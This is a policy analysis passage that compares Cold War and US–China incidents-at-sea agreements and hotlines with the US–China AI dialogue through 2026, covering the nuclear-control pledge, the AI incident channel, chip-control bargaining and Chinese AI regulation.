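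The United States proposed talks in the spring of 1968, but the Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970. Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, think it probably accepted mainly because it feared escalation. The Soviet navy had just held an exercise with more than 200 ships, and a Soviet interpreter later said privately that its leaders worried about the maturity and seamanship of some young captains. By then the Soviet Union also had spy ships off the American coast, and these were as easy to harass as American ones.

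### What the two navies agreed

According to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, naval staffs negotiated the Incidents at Sea Agreement in two nine-day sessions and kept it away from political attention. The Soviets wanted fixed minimum distances between ships and aircraft. The Americans refused, and the Soviets gave way on the understanding that they could raise the matter again. The two sides settled on general rules of conduct, which US Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

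The main rules are simple:

- Ships stay well clear of each other and do not hinder the other side's formations, or its carriers when they are launching or recovering aircraft.
- Spy ships may follow a vessel, but not so closely that they endanger it.
- Nobody simulates an attack, launches objects towards a passing ship or shines lights at its bridge.
- Pilots approach with caution and do not perform aerobatics over ships.
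- Ships that are manoeuvring near each other use agreed signals. In the first year, the two navies added special ones so that captains could tell each other what they intended to do.
- Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of anything that might endanger ships or aircraft.

A navy that thought the other had broken a rule complained through its naval attaché, the officer who represents it at an embassy. Delegations from the two navies also met every year, in alternating capitals, to review the past year's incidents. The ships involved could see violations themselves, so the agreement reached the top of the five-level scale, a verified obligation, without inspectors.

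Vice Admiral John Weinel, who led the American team at the first review in 1973, told its members to show no interest in secrets and to admit that the Russians might be right. When the airline lost the Soviet delegation's luggage, Weinel falsely told his counterpart, Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev, that the Americans were still searching it. Alekseyev praised Weinel's honesty for the rest of the visit, according to *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler 2016). The review produced a protocol against mock attacks on civilian ships.

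The reviews were confidential, and the US Navy had a stamp for papers that only Americans and Soviets were to see. At one review in the 1980s, a Soviet admiral admitted that one of his pilots had broken the rules and said the pilot would be punished, which he probably would not have said in public.

The meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. In April 1980 the US Navy counted eight Soviet violations around a single American ship, the *Harlan County*, and its leaders considered postponing the review scheduled for May in Moscow. A Pentagon lawyer argued that the United States could seek redress there, and the delegation went but declined the usual lavish entertainment. Winkler (2022) recounts in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that the Soviet officers kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

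### Why incidents became rarer

The number of incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement, according to Pedrozo's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (2012). Pedrozo takes these figures from another author, and it is unclear what they count. In *Incidents at Sea*, a review of David Winkler's history of the subject, Bogart reports that the book lists only about 250 hostile encounters before the agreement, so the figure of 100 a year must include many minor ones.

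The fall in incidents may also have had other causes. Relations between the superpowers were improving in 1972, which might have calmed their navies anyway. Incidents had already dropped sharply in late 1968 and 1969, before negotiations began, and then risen again in 1970, so a two-year fall could have been another lull.

Later events are better evidence. During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident. Relations collapsed after the invasion of Afghanistan, so better relations can't explain the restraint that followed. In 1985 Navy Secretary John Lehman still described the frequency of incidents as "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early 1970s". In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet ships harassed the Americans and Japanese who were searching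 for the wreckage. The US Navy complained under the agreement, and the harassment stopped.

The agreement therefore probably caused much of the decline, but nearly all the testimony is American. McKinney (2019), reviewing *Incidents at Sea*, points out that Winkler used almost no Russian sources, so Western historians may have missed other reasons for Soviet commanders' restraint.

The agreement covered only the high seas, so it did not help when the two sides disagreed about whether a ship had the right to be in certain waters. In February 1988 two American warships asserted a right of passage by sailing through waters off Crimea that the Soviet Union claimed, and Soviet warships rammed both of them. The dispute ended in September 1989, when the Soviet Union acknowledged the right and the United States accepted that it no longer needed to demonstrate it.

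### The Chinese versions

The United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998. It set up regular meetings on safety at sea and in the air, but its rules were vaguer than those of the 1972 US–Soviet agreement and it had no system of signals. American officers came to the meetings to work out procedures for their crews, while Chinese officers wanted to discuss wider political and military questions.

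Other arrangements gradually filled the gaps. In April 2014 China and twenty other Pacific countries reaffirmed the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, a set of signals and safety procedures for naval ships. The code is voluntary and provides no way to settle disputes. That November the American and Chinese defence ministers signed a memorandum that included a ban on simulating attacks by aiming guns or fire-control radar, and they added rules for aircraft in 2015. By then China had accepted, on paper, most of the rules that the Soviet Union had accepted.

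The two countries also set up a hotline for their leaders in 1998 and one for their defence chiefs in 2008. The defence line is a procedure for arranging a call, in which one side makes a request and the other has at least 48 hours to respond.

*Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) reviews how China responded to American calls in past crises. A former Pentagon adviser described the 2009 case in Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023).

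| Crisis | What happened when Americans tried to make contact |
|---|---|
| 1999: American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | President Jiang Zemin refused President Clinton's call for several days |
| 2001: an American and a Chinese military aircraft collide | The foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the ambassador's call |
| 2009: Chinese ships surround an American surveillance ship | Nobody picked up, and officials talked about 24 hours later |
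| 2016: a Chinese ship seizes an American underwater drone | The ship acknowledged radio messages, then ignored them |
| 2020: Beijing fears an American attack before the US election | China's top general took the call |
| 2022: Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House, visits Taiwan | The defence secretary and the top general could not reach their counterparts |
| 2023: the United States shoots down a Chinese balloon | The defence minister refused the call |

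The collision of 1 April 2001 was the first serious test of the consultation agreement. A Chinese fighter intercepted an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane about seventy miles off the island of Hainan and struck it. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on Hainan, where China held the crew for eleven days. Officials did not hold a special meeting under the agreement until September. *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building* (Griffiths 2010) concludes that the agreement apparently did nothing to prevent or resolve the incident.

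In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a large Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Washington called it a spy balloon, and Beijing said it was gathering weather data. Within hours Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, who declined. China's defence ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation. The equipment worked, but Chinese officials evidently did not share the American belief that the hotline had been set up for exactly this kind of event.

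The 2020 call shows that China does answer when it fears an attack and Washington can tell it something it wants to know. Chinese leaders thought President Trump might start a military crisis before the election and wanted to know whether he would. Participants in Track 2 talks, which involve only outside experts, had passed this worry on to the Pentagon, and General Mark Milley then reassured his counterpart.

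### The Chinese objection

International law gives a coastal state special economic rights in a zone up to 200 nautical miles from its shore. The United States, like most countries, holds that foreign military ships and aircraft may operate there freely. China regards American surveillance in its zone as hostile and illegal. Rules that make encounters safer also make this surveillance safer, and if China accepted them it would seem to concede that the Americans are entitled to be there. Chinese leaders therefore see such rules as "seatbelts for speeders", in Freeman and McFarland's phrase, and think they embolden the United States.

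Suppose American planes make 1,000 surveillance flights a year near China, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision. New rules cut the chance to 1 in 10,000, and the United States responds by doubling the number of flights. Expected collisions fall from one a year to one every five years. But China now faces twice as many flights off its coast, and if it minds the extra flights more than it values the drop in collisions, the rules have made it worse off.

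Redden and Saunders go further and argue that China deliberately creates some of the danger so that the Americans will give up surveillance as too risky. A Chinese officer told American counterparts that his side cared about its people's safety, but more about national security. A government that is using the danger to crews as leverage will not be persuaded by rules written to protect both sides' crews.

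The objection is weaker if the surveillance would continue anyway. The United States resumed its flights in May 2001, weeks after the collision. If the risk does not keep the Americans away, China gains little by keeping the encounters dangerous.

Soviet leaders accepted the 1972 rules partly because they also protected Soviet spy ships. In 2012 Redden and Saunders expected China's interests to move in the same direction over the next ten to fifteen years, as its navy began to operate farther from home. China has since built aircraft carriers and sent its ships to distant waters more often, but Freeman and McFarland, writing near the end of that period, still found Beijing reluctant to use the channels in a crisis.

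### Suspending talks as a punishment

China has also closed channels to punish the United States. After Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing cancelled three sets of military talks, including the meetings under the 1998 maritime agreement. It also suspended climate talks, which had nothing to do with Taiwan. That November the two presidents agreed to resume a range of dialogues, but the military channels stayed largely closed until the presidents met again a year later. In July 2024 China halted talks on nuclear arms control and nonproliferation to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. The two governments had held only one round of those talks, in November 2023.

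Suspending talks is a convenient penalty because everyone notices it, and the government imposing it loses little and can reverse it at any time. It hurts most when the other side wants the talks more, and American officials have said publicly for years how much they want them. Beijing can also get something in return for reopening a channel. Freeman and McFarland find that China usually breaks off contact during a crisis and negotiates new communication arrangements afterwards to repair relations. Beijing could also suspend the AI incident line that American officials announced before the September 2026 summit (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

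Washington has also postponed or cancelled talks after incidents. It delayed the naval review with the Soviets by six months in 1985, after the killing of an American officer in East Germany, and it cancelled a visit to Beijing by Secretary of State Antony Blinken over the balloon. But it generally kept the naval channel with Moscow open when it closed others, and by the 1980s the reviews were the only direct contact between the two militaries, according to Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at sea*.

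### Why some channels are answered

The Soviet and Chinese arrangements differ both in design and in how much each government wanted them to work, so these two cases can't show how much design matters by itself. They do suggest which features help when both sides have some interest in talking.

One feature of the 1972 rules was a defined trigger. They named particular acts, so an officer could complain about a light shone at a ship's bridge without first deciding whether there was a crisis. Agreements to notify another country before a missile launch work similarly, and *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) finds that the modest, clearly defined ones have lasted. The US–China defence line has no such list, so each side could decide for itself whether the balloon qualified.

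Someone must also have the authority to answer. Naval attachés and admirals handled complaints under the 1972 agreement. But Chinese officials below the top leadership can hardly say anything until their leaders have agreed on a response, which may take days, and they risk accusations of foreign influence if they talk to a foreign government on their own. Freeman and McFarland therefore favor a proposal by the risk researcher Christian Ruhl for a text-only line that would let a lower-level official confirm receipt of a message without formally replying. The first hotline between Washington and Moscow also carried text, which gave leaders time to think.

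Routine contact helps only if the two sides discuss real problems. David Sedney, who negotiated the defence line for the United States, recalled that the Chinese answered test calls and holiday greetings but promised to call back about anything sensitive, and then did not. The naval reviews, by contrast, dealt with actual complaints every year, so both sides were used to hearing bad news. *A Crisis in Communication* (Chen, 2023) argues that the US–China hotline should be kept for true emergencies. That is compatible with routine discussion of real problems if lower-ranking officers deal with minor incidents through another channel.

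Finally, a channel lasts longer if it is insulated from politics. Secrecy helped the American and Soviet navies, but it would be harder to keep now that each side publishes videos of the other's manoeuvres. The Soviet navy also had reason to protect the agreement, because no other Soviet service had such a relationship with its American counterpart. Winkler, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, adds that Warner and Gorshkov signed for their governments, while the Chinese agreements are only between defence ministries. He notes that Beijing has repeatedly ordered its ministry to break off contact, and suggests that the American and Chinese presidents sign the next agreement. The 1972 agreement has outlasted the Soviet Union. The American and Russian navies still held their annual review in Moscow in May 2021, seven years after Russia seized Crimea, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian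 Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

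## What the US–China AI talks have produced

American and Chinese specialists began unofficial discussions of the military dangers of AI in 2019, and their governments held their first talks on AI in 2024. By early December 2026, the two governments had affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They had also agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. There is no public sign that any laboratory in either country has changed how it tests or releases models because of these talks.

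### Unofficial talks since 2019

The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing started a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019. John Allen, a retired Marine general who then ran Brookings, led the American side, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, led the Chinese side. The participants wanted to prevent weapons that use AI from accidentally starting or widening a war. They discussed which targets such weapons should never attack and how closely people should supervise them.

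The talks' most concrete product is a glossary of what the American and Chinese participants mean by particular AI terms. Translation alone can cause misunderstandings, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". An American who proposes talks on AI safety may be thinking of models that escape human control. A Chinese official may take the subject to include hackers, fraud and politically unwelcome content. The two could agree to improve AI *anquan* but have different ideas of what they had promised. A glossary helps only if officials use it, and there is little public evidence that they do.

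The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in October 2023, are closer to Pugwash. Their conveners include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell from the West and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin from China. The participants first met at Ditchley Park, an English country house, then in Beijing in March 2024, Venice that September and Shanghai in July 2025. They published a statement each time.

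In Beijing they proposed "red lines" for AI. A system should not copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers. In Venice they asked governments to prepare together for AI emergencies and to make developers show that their systems stay within the red lines.

These statements show that prominent Chinese scientists share the fears of their Western colleagues, but the meetings may not have persuaded anyone, since scientists who were already worried were the most likely to attend. Few participants could commit an organisation to anything. An exception was Zhang Peng, the head of Zhipu AI, whose company signed the safety pledges in Seoul two months after he attended the Beijing meeting. The meeting may have encouraged him, but the summit's hosts also asked many other companies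 to sign, and most of those agreed without sending anyone to Beijing.

Unofficial contact has continued alongside the government talks. In October 2026 Brookings hosted a discussion of how to make the official dialogue useful, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

### Bletchley and Geneva

The British government invited China to the first global AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, although some British politicians objected. Vice President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo attended for the United States, and Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, for China. Both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, along with the European Union and 26 other countries. The signatories acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to keep studying the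 risks together.

The countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, including the United States and China, did not promise to adopt any particular safety practice. On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed that governments should help test new models before release. China had acknowledged the danger by signing the declaration, but it did not join this agreement, which was the most practical effort to deal with it. Later summits did not bring the two countries closer. In Paris in February 2025, China signed the final statement and the United States refused.

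Two weeks after Bletchley, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco and agreed to hold government talks on AI, which took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, in the newsletter Geopolitechs, reports that the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, which included senior officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation, and China's science, industry, planning and internet agencies sent people in a supporting role.

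The Americans wanted to discuss the risks of advanced AI and raised its misuse, "including by China". The Chinese objected strongly to American restrictions on their AI industry, above all the export controls on advanced chips. They also wanted the United Nations to take the lead in governing AI, which the Americans did not endorse. The meeting ended without a joint statement, a cooperation project or any new rules. Afterwards the Americans called the discussions "candid and constructive", and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive".

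### Why Geneva produced so little

A common American explanation is that Washington sent people who understood the technology, while Beijing sent diplomats who wanted to talk about chips. The make-up of the delegations partly supports this. According to Geopolitechs, Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady its relationship with Washington, as it had earlier seen talks on climate change. The foreign ministry's America department was a sensible choice for that purpose. Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing AI risks and chose its delegation accordingly.

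But the problem was harder to fix than this explanation suggests. Chinese agencies that regulate AI attended, though they did not lead. If their engineers had done most of the talking, the Americans might have learned more about how Chinese laboratories test their models, but the two governments would still have disagreed about chips.

Neither delegation could give the other what it wanted, so each could only state its position and listen to the other's. The Biden administration considered the chip controls a matter of national security and would not bargain over them. The Chinese diplomats did not run their country's AI policy and could not promise new safety rules for its laboratories.

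The Geneva talks produced no agreement, but they lasted only one day, and Geopolitechs considers them a modest success because the two rivals discussed a very sensitive technology calmly and said they wanted to continue. The real failure was that the two governments agreed to a second round but never held it, so officials could not return with answers to each other's questions. The US and Soviet navies, by contrast, met every year to review the previous year's complaints.

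### The pledge on nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents, at a summit in Lima. Both the White House and the official Chinese account reported that the two leaders had affirmed the need for humans to control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Geopolitechs, this was the first time the two countries' leaders had formally confirmed that AI should not decide on nuclear strikes.

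The pledge covers the decision to fire but not the information on which a president bases it. Suppose an AI system that analyses satellite data mistakenly reports twenty incoming missiles. The president, who has a few minutes to decide, believes the report and orders a counterattack. A human made the decision, so nobody has broken the pledge, but an AI error caused the war. American policy since 2022 has been stricter, requiring a human to take part in the steps that inform the president's decision as well as those that carry it out.

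China probably gave up very little by making the pledge. The Communist Party insists on strict control of the armed forces, and its leaders are unlikely to want a computer to start a nuclear war without their approval. Outsiders also have almost no way to check compliance. The pledge's main value may be as a basis for more detailed promises, including ones about warning systems.

### Did unofficial talks prepare the pledge?

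Track 2 diplomacy could plausibly have led to the nuclear pledge, as its supporters claim. Experts from both countries had been discussing the military uses of AI for five years, and some of them knew senior officials. But no public document seems to show that an official took the idea for the pledge from one of their meetings, and no participant seems to have published an account as specific as the American testimony about how Mikhail Millionshchikov changed his mind on missile defence.

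The pledge's origin is unclear from its wording. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France all promised human control of nuclear weapons, so Chinese officials could have found the phrase in public documents. In early May 2024, shortly before the Geneva meeting, an American official publicly urged China and Russia to make the same promise.

The evidence for the official talks is somewhat better. The White House presented the Lima results as building on a "candid and constructive" AI dialogue between the governments. The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, also credits Geneva with producing the pledge. Still, six months passed between Geneva and Lima, and governments like to say that their meetings produced results. Xi may have agreed mainly because he wanted a friendly last meeting with Biden and the pledge required him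 to give up little.

If official requests alone gave the pledge a 70 percent chance, the unofficial talks could have added at most 30 percentage points. A contribution of 5 or 10 points seems more realistic, though nobody can measure it. The unofficial talks would have helped most if Chinese officials were suspicious of the American request. A question about nuclear command can look like an attempt to learn military secrets. Chinese experts who had heard the American reasoning for years could have explained that it was not.

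### Beijing, May 2026

The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years, according to aisafetychina. After Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, many people expected Washington to revive the talks, but it showed little interest and negotiated mainly about chips. Chinese supporters of dialogue kept calling for it. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for new government talks. At the Munich Security Conference in February, Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks.

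The governments acted when Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15. By then, Mythos, a new model from the American company Anthropic, had alarmed people in both capitals. In a television interview about the trip, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described Mythos as a sudden jump in ability and said he expected similar jumps from OpenAI and Google. The same week, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading Chinese foreign policy institute, cited Mythos as evidence that AI risks had become a global problem. The model's abilities probably did more to restart the talks than the experts' appeals, much as the Cuban Missile Crisis did more than an American speech to interest Soviet leaders in nuclear locks. But the experts had already prepared arguments and lists of topics that officials could use.

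The two sides wanted different things from the new dialogue. Bessent wanted a protocol of "best practices" to keep powerful models away from criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors. Both countries shared that interest, but the protocol also suited the United States, which would have more advanced models to protect. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but found them hard to combine with competition. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, suggested that both countries "check brakes before setting off", a phrase that could cover almost any safety measure.

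Some Chinese scholars set conditions. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favoured exchanging methods for evaluating models and reporting incidents, as long as both sides shared theirs. She wrote that China would not accept a passive role in risk assessments or compliance systems that Washington alone had defined. She also warned against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models, cloud services and scientific exchange. Her views are not official policy, but in aisafetychina's view, essays like hers help shape the debate in China.

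China's foreign ministry announced on 19 May that the presidents had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. The White House had not formally announced it by then, although Bessent called the planned talks one of the summit's three most important achievements.

### Trade negotiators take over

Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they began in September, four months after the summit. Trade negotiators held them in New York on the weekend of 19 and 20 September. Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng, who manages China's economic relations with the United States. China's commerce ministry described the AI talks as part of the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

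This arrangement solved one of Geneva's problems, because Bessent and He had direct access to their presidents and could make deals on other subjects, such as tariffs. But neither is responsible for making AI models safe, and the published accounts list no technical specialists among the participants. The arrangement also tied the AI talks to a trade relationship that often breaks down. If the tariff truce collapses, the two sides may stop meeting about AI too.

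Shortly before the New York meeting, Bessent said the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" (Curi and Caputo, *Scoop*, 2026). At the meeting, the Americans proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could threaten national security. Bessent told reporters that relations between the two leading AI powers should move from "opaque to more transparency" (ABC News, *Bessent*, 2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, said only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI".

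Xi visited the White House that Thursday. According to Xinhua's account, *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (李 and 颜, 2026), he wanted the two countries to continue the dialogue, work together to prevent the misuse of AI and keep the technology under human control. He also said they should each develop their own strengths instead of guarding against each other. An American official would have heard that last remark as another complaint about chip controls. Trump resisted new curbs on AI, according to *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026).

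The summit ended on 25 September without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House announced the dialogue and the incident channel in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China published its version the next day.

Berkowitz pointed out that neither government explained what would count as an incident or how much one side would have to tell the other. If criminals downloaded a free Chinese model, removed its safeguards and used it to shut down an American hospital, Washington might say the channel is meant for such incidents. Beijing might reply that the criminals were responsible and that no Chinese company knew about the attack. The two governments need to agree on how to classify such cases before one happens, because afterwards each will want the definition that suits it.

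### Shenzhen and the dialogue due in November

Speaking in New York on 10 November, Bessent said that besides the incident channel, he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This is the closest the American government has come to putting a specific laboratory practice on the agenda. Laboratories in both countries might learn something useful from such an exchange, but it was still only a plan when Bessent spoke.

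Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. He Lifeng and the foreign minister, Wang Yi, accompanied Xi. Trump told the summit that the United States opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). That position leaves room for a bilateral agreement but makes a binding one less likely.

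After returning to Washington, Bessent gave an interview, reported by AsiaOne, in which he described the presidents' agreement on military AI in three different ways. He first said humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement.

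The differences matter in practice. Many warships have guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a sailor would react too slowly. If such a gun used AI, it would violate the first version but probably not the other two. The third version would allow a general to order an offensive and then let thousands of drones choose their own targets.

It is also unclear whether the new dialogue met in November, as both governments had promised in September. There seems to be no public report of a separate session or any decision from it. On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri in Caixin, still described the next round as scheduled for that month. Officials may have met quietly in Shenzhen, the governments may have decided that the presidents' conversation was enough, or they may have missed their deadline. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December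 at the G20 summit in Miami.

A short delay would not matter much. The greater worry is that outsiders cannot tell whether a dialogue that meets in secret and publishes nothing is doing useful work. Confidentiality helped American and Soviet naval officers admit mistakes in their reviews, but both governments acknowledged that the reviews took place.

### The American and Chinese versions

The two governments have not published a joint text on AI in 2026. Each has issued its own account, and the accounts agree most closely on the promise to keep talking.

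| Occasion | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Talks on best practices, to keep powerful models from non-state actors | A government dialogue on AI, with no scope given |
| Washington, September | An "SI" dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November", and a channel for "SI incidents" | An "AI" dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "in November", and a channel for "AI incidents" |
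| Shenzhen, November | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | Closer coordination against AI safety risks, with AI always under human control |

The September versions, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, are almost identical apart from the name of the technology, so the two sides must have compared drafts. The different names probably do no harm as long as both governments know they mean the same thing. Xinhua avoids choosing between the names in its Chinese report on the Shenzhen meeting, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), where Xi speaks of "artificial intelligence" and Trump of "super intelligence".

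The Shenzhen accounts differ on whether Xi's call for human control of AI covered military decisions. Bessent said it did, while Xinhua reported only a general call. Xi may have agreed to Bessent's version in private, or Bessent may have applied a general remark to the armed forces. In 2024, by contrast, both governments published the same commitment on nuclear weapons. American officials would be unwise to rely on the military understanding until Beijing confirms it in its own words.

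American officials tend to announce specific measures, such as an alert system or an exchange of testing methods, while Chinese officials speak about principles and the health of the relationship. This may only reflect different habits, since Bessent gives many interviews and Chinese leaders give almost none. But as a result, most of what is publicly known about the practical agenda comes from Bessent, who has good reason to present the talks as a success.

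### Chips in exchange for safety

Beijing has asked for relief from chip controls since Geneva, but Washington has tightened them. The Commerce Department did so again on 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The new measures also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said afterwards that the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia, was still the best one China could buy.

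The same day, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, replied that nobody should form closed and exclusive groups in AI (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). She did not say that China would stop safety talks over the agreement, and Xi discussed AI with Trump later that week. Beijing evidently wants the controls lifted but has not made this a condition for talks.

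In a bargain, Washington would relax its chip controls and Beijing would adopt safety practices in return. The idea is appealing because chips are among the few things the United States could offer that would matter to Chinese AI companies. China has also sometimes made concessions on arms exports in return for a material reward or a better relationship.

Giving Chinese companies more chips in return for a safety practice could still increase the risk of accidents, because the chips would let them build more powerful models, or more of them. Suppose they release ten advanced models a year, each with a 1 percent chance of causing a serious accident. If they adopt tests that cut the chance to 0.8 percent, but the extra chips let them release thirteen models a year, the expected number of accidents rises from 0.10 to 0.104 a year. If the tests cut the chance to 0.5 percent, the number falls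 to 0.065, about a third lower than before. The case for the trade therefore depends on how well the safety practice works, which the two countries' specialists have barely begun to discuss. The calculation also leaves out the military advantage China might gain, which the chip controls are mainly meant to prevent.

Timing is another difficulty, because a company can abandon a safety test the day after it receives chips that will work for years. Washington could reduce this problem by offering rented computing power in overseas data centres instead of chips, since it can cut off access if China breaks its promise. The November measures restrict this kind of access, so Washington could offer to restore some of it.

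China may not want the chips that Washington is most willing to sell. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips, although he thought they were many years behind. If Beijing is willing to forgo second-tier chips to help its own industry, it will not make major safety commitments to get them. Only the best chips, which Washington least wants China to have, would be a strong incentive.

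Finally, rewarding China for safety measures could discourage it from taking steps it would otherwise take for its own benefit. If Washington offers something in return for safety tests, Beijing has a reason to hold them back until it has a deal. The risk is smallest for practices that Chinese companies would never adopt on their own, such as limiting the release of their most capable models' weights.

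### How far the results got

| Result | Who agreed to it | Outcome level |
|---|---|---|
| Brookings–Tsinghua glossary | Outside experts | 2 (shared terms), among the participants |
| Statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety | Scientists and a few executives | 2, among the participants |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Both governments, with many others | 2, since it commits nobody to a particular practice |
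| Geneva meeting, 2024 | No agreement | 1 (knowledge of the other side's practice), at most |
| Nuclear pledge, 2024 | Both presidents | 4 (mutual pledge) |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Both governments | 4, but only for the promise to talk and to warn |
| Exchange of testing practice, November 2026 | Announced by the United States | None yet, and 1 if it takes place |
| Human involvement in military decisions, November 2026 | Both presidents, according to Bessent | 4 if China confirms it |

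The incident channel is the hardest result to classify. A promise to warn each other is a mutual pledge, but the two governments have not said publicly what they must report. On 10 November Bessent still described the channel as something the countries had agreed to establish. If officials define the incidents and start sending real warnings, the channel could improve safety more than the nuclear pledge, because AI incidents are much more likely than a computer launching nuclear weapons.

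The governments reached level 4 on two subjects without much visible progress on levels 1 and 2. Presidents can make a short pledge in an afternoon, but specialists may need years to agree on what counts as a dangerous ability or an adequate test. The nuclear pledge could work without such agreement because "human control" of a launch decision is fairly easy to understand. A pledge to test AI models before release would need it, because otherwise each government could decide for itself what counts as a test.

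Nothing in the table is at level 3 (unilateral adoption), perhaps partly because changes in a laboratory's practice are hard to see from abroad. A summit document would not show that a Chinese engineer had copied a test from an American company's safety report, or that a regulator had required the same test after an accident in China.

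## How AI safety practice is made inside China

China already has some of the AI safety norms that talks are meant to export to it. Chinese companies must register and test AI models before offering them to the public, while American federal law requires neither. But Chinese regulators built their system mainly to control information. Most Chinese work on catastrophic risks, such as engineered pandemics or AI systems that escape human control, is recent and voluntary.

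### What companies in China must do

According to *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026), China has written the world's most extensive and detailed AI regulations over the past four years. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, runs the most important part. Companies register generative AI services with it, and developers of large language models must also complete a security assessment.

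Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that the CAC's director is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department, which helps explain what the assessments test. The Foreign Affairs essay *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026) describes how regulators and companies concentrated on "content security", or keeping models from producing politically sensitive text. A model that passes a test of what it says about the Party can still help a criminal attack a power grid.

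Other binding rules protect social order or consumers. Companies must label AI-generated content, and in 2026 the CAC penalised the makers of several apps, including the video editor Jianying, for failing to do so (Mills, *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, 2026). Rules on companion chatbots took effect on 15 July 2026. Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation behind the aisafetychina newsletter, compared the draft with the final text and found that regulators had strengthened protections for children but eased most other duties on companies (*China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, 2026). For example, they dropped a requirement that a human take over when a user seems suicidal.

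Chinese companies already submit models for testing, so the CAC could add questions about biological weapons to an existing test, whereas the US government would first have to make testing mandatory. So far there is little sign that the CAC will do this. In July 2026 Chinese authorities began building a new safety benchmark for large models, but *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) mentions data leaks and false answers as the risks it is meant to cover.

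A broader law may be coming. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for a model's whole life cycle. Developers would have to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, according to 凤凰网's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026). Wang also promised transition periods and "sandboxes", in which companies can try new products under lighter rules.

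### Guidance on catastrophic risk

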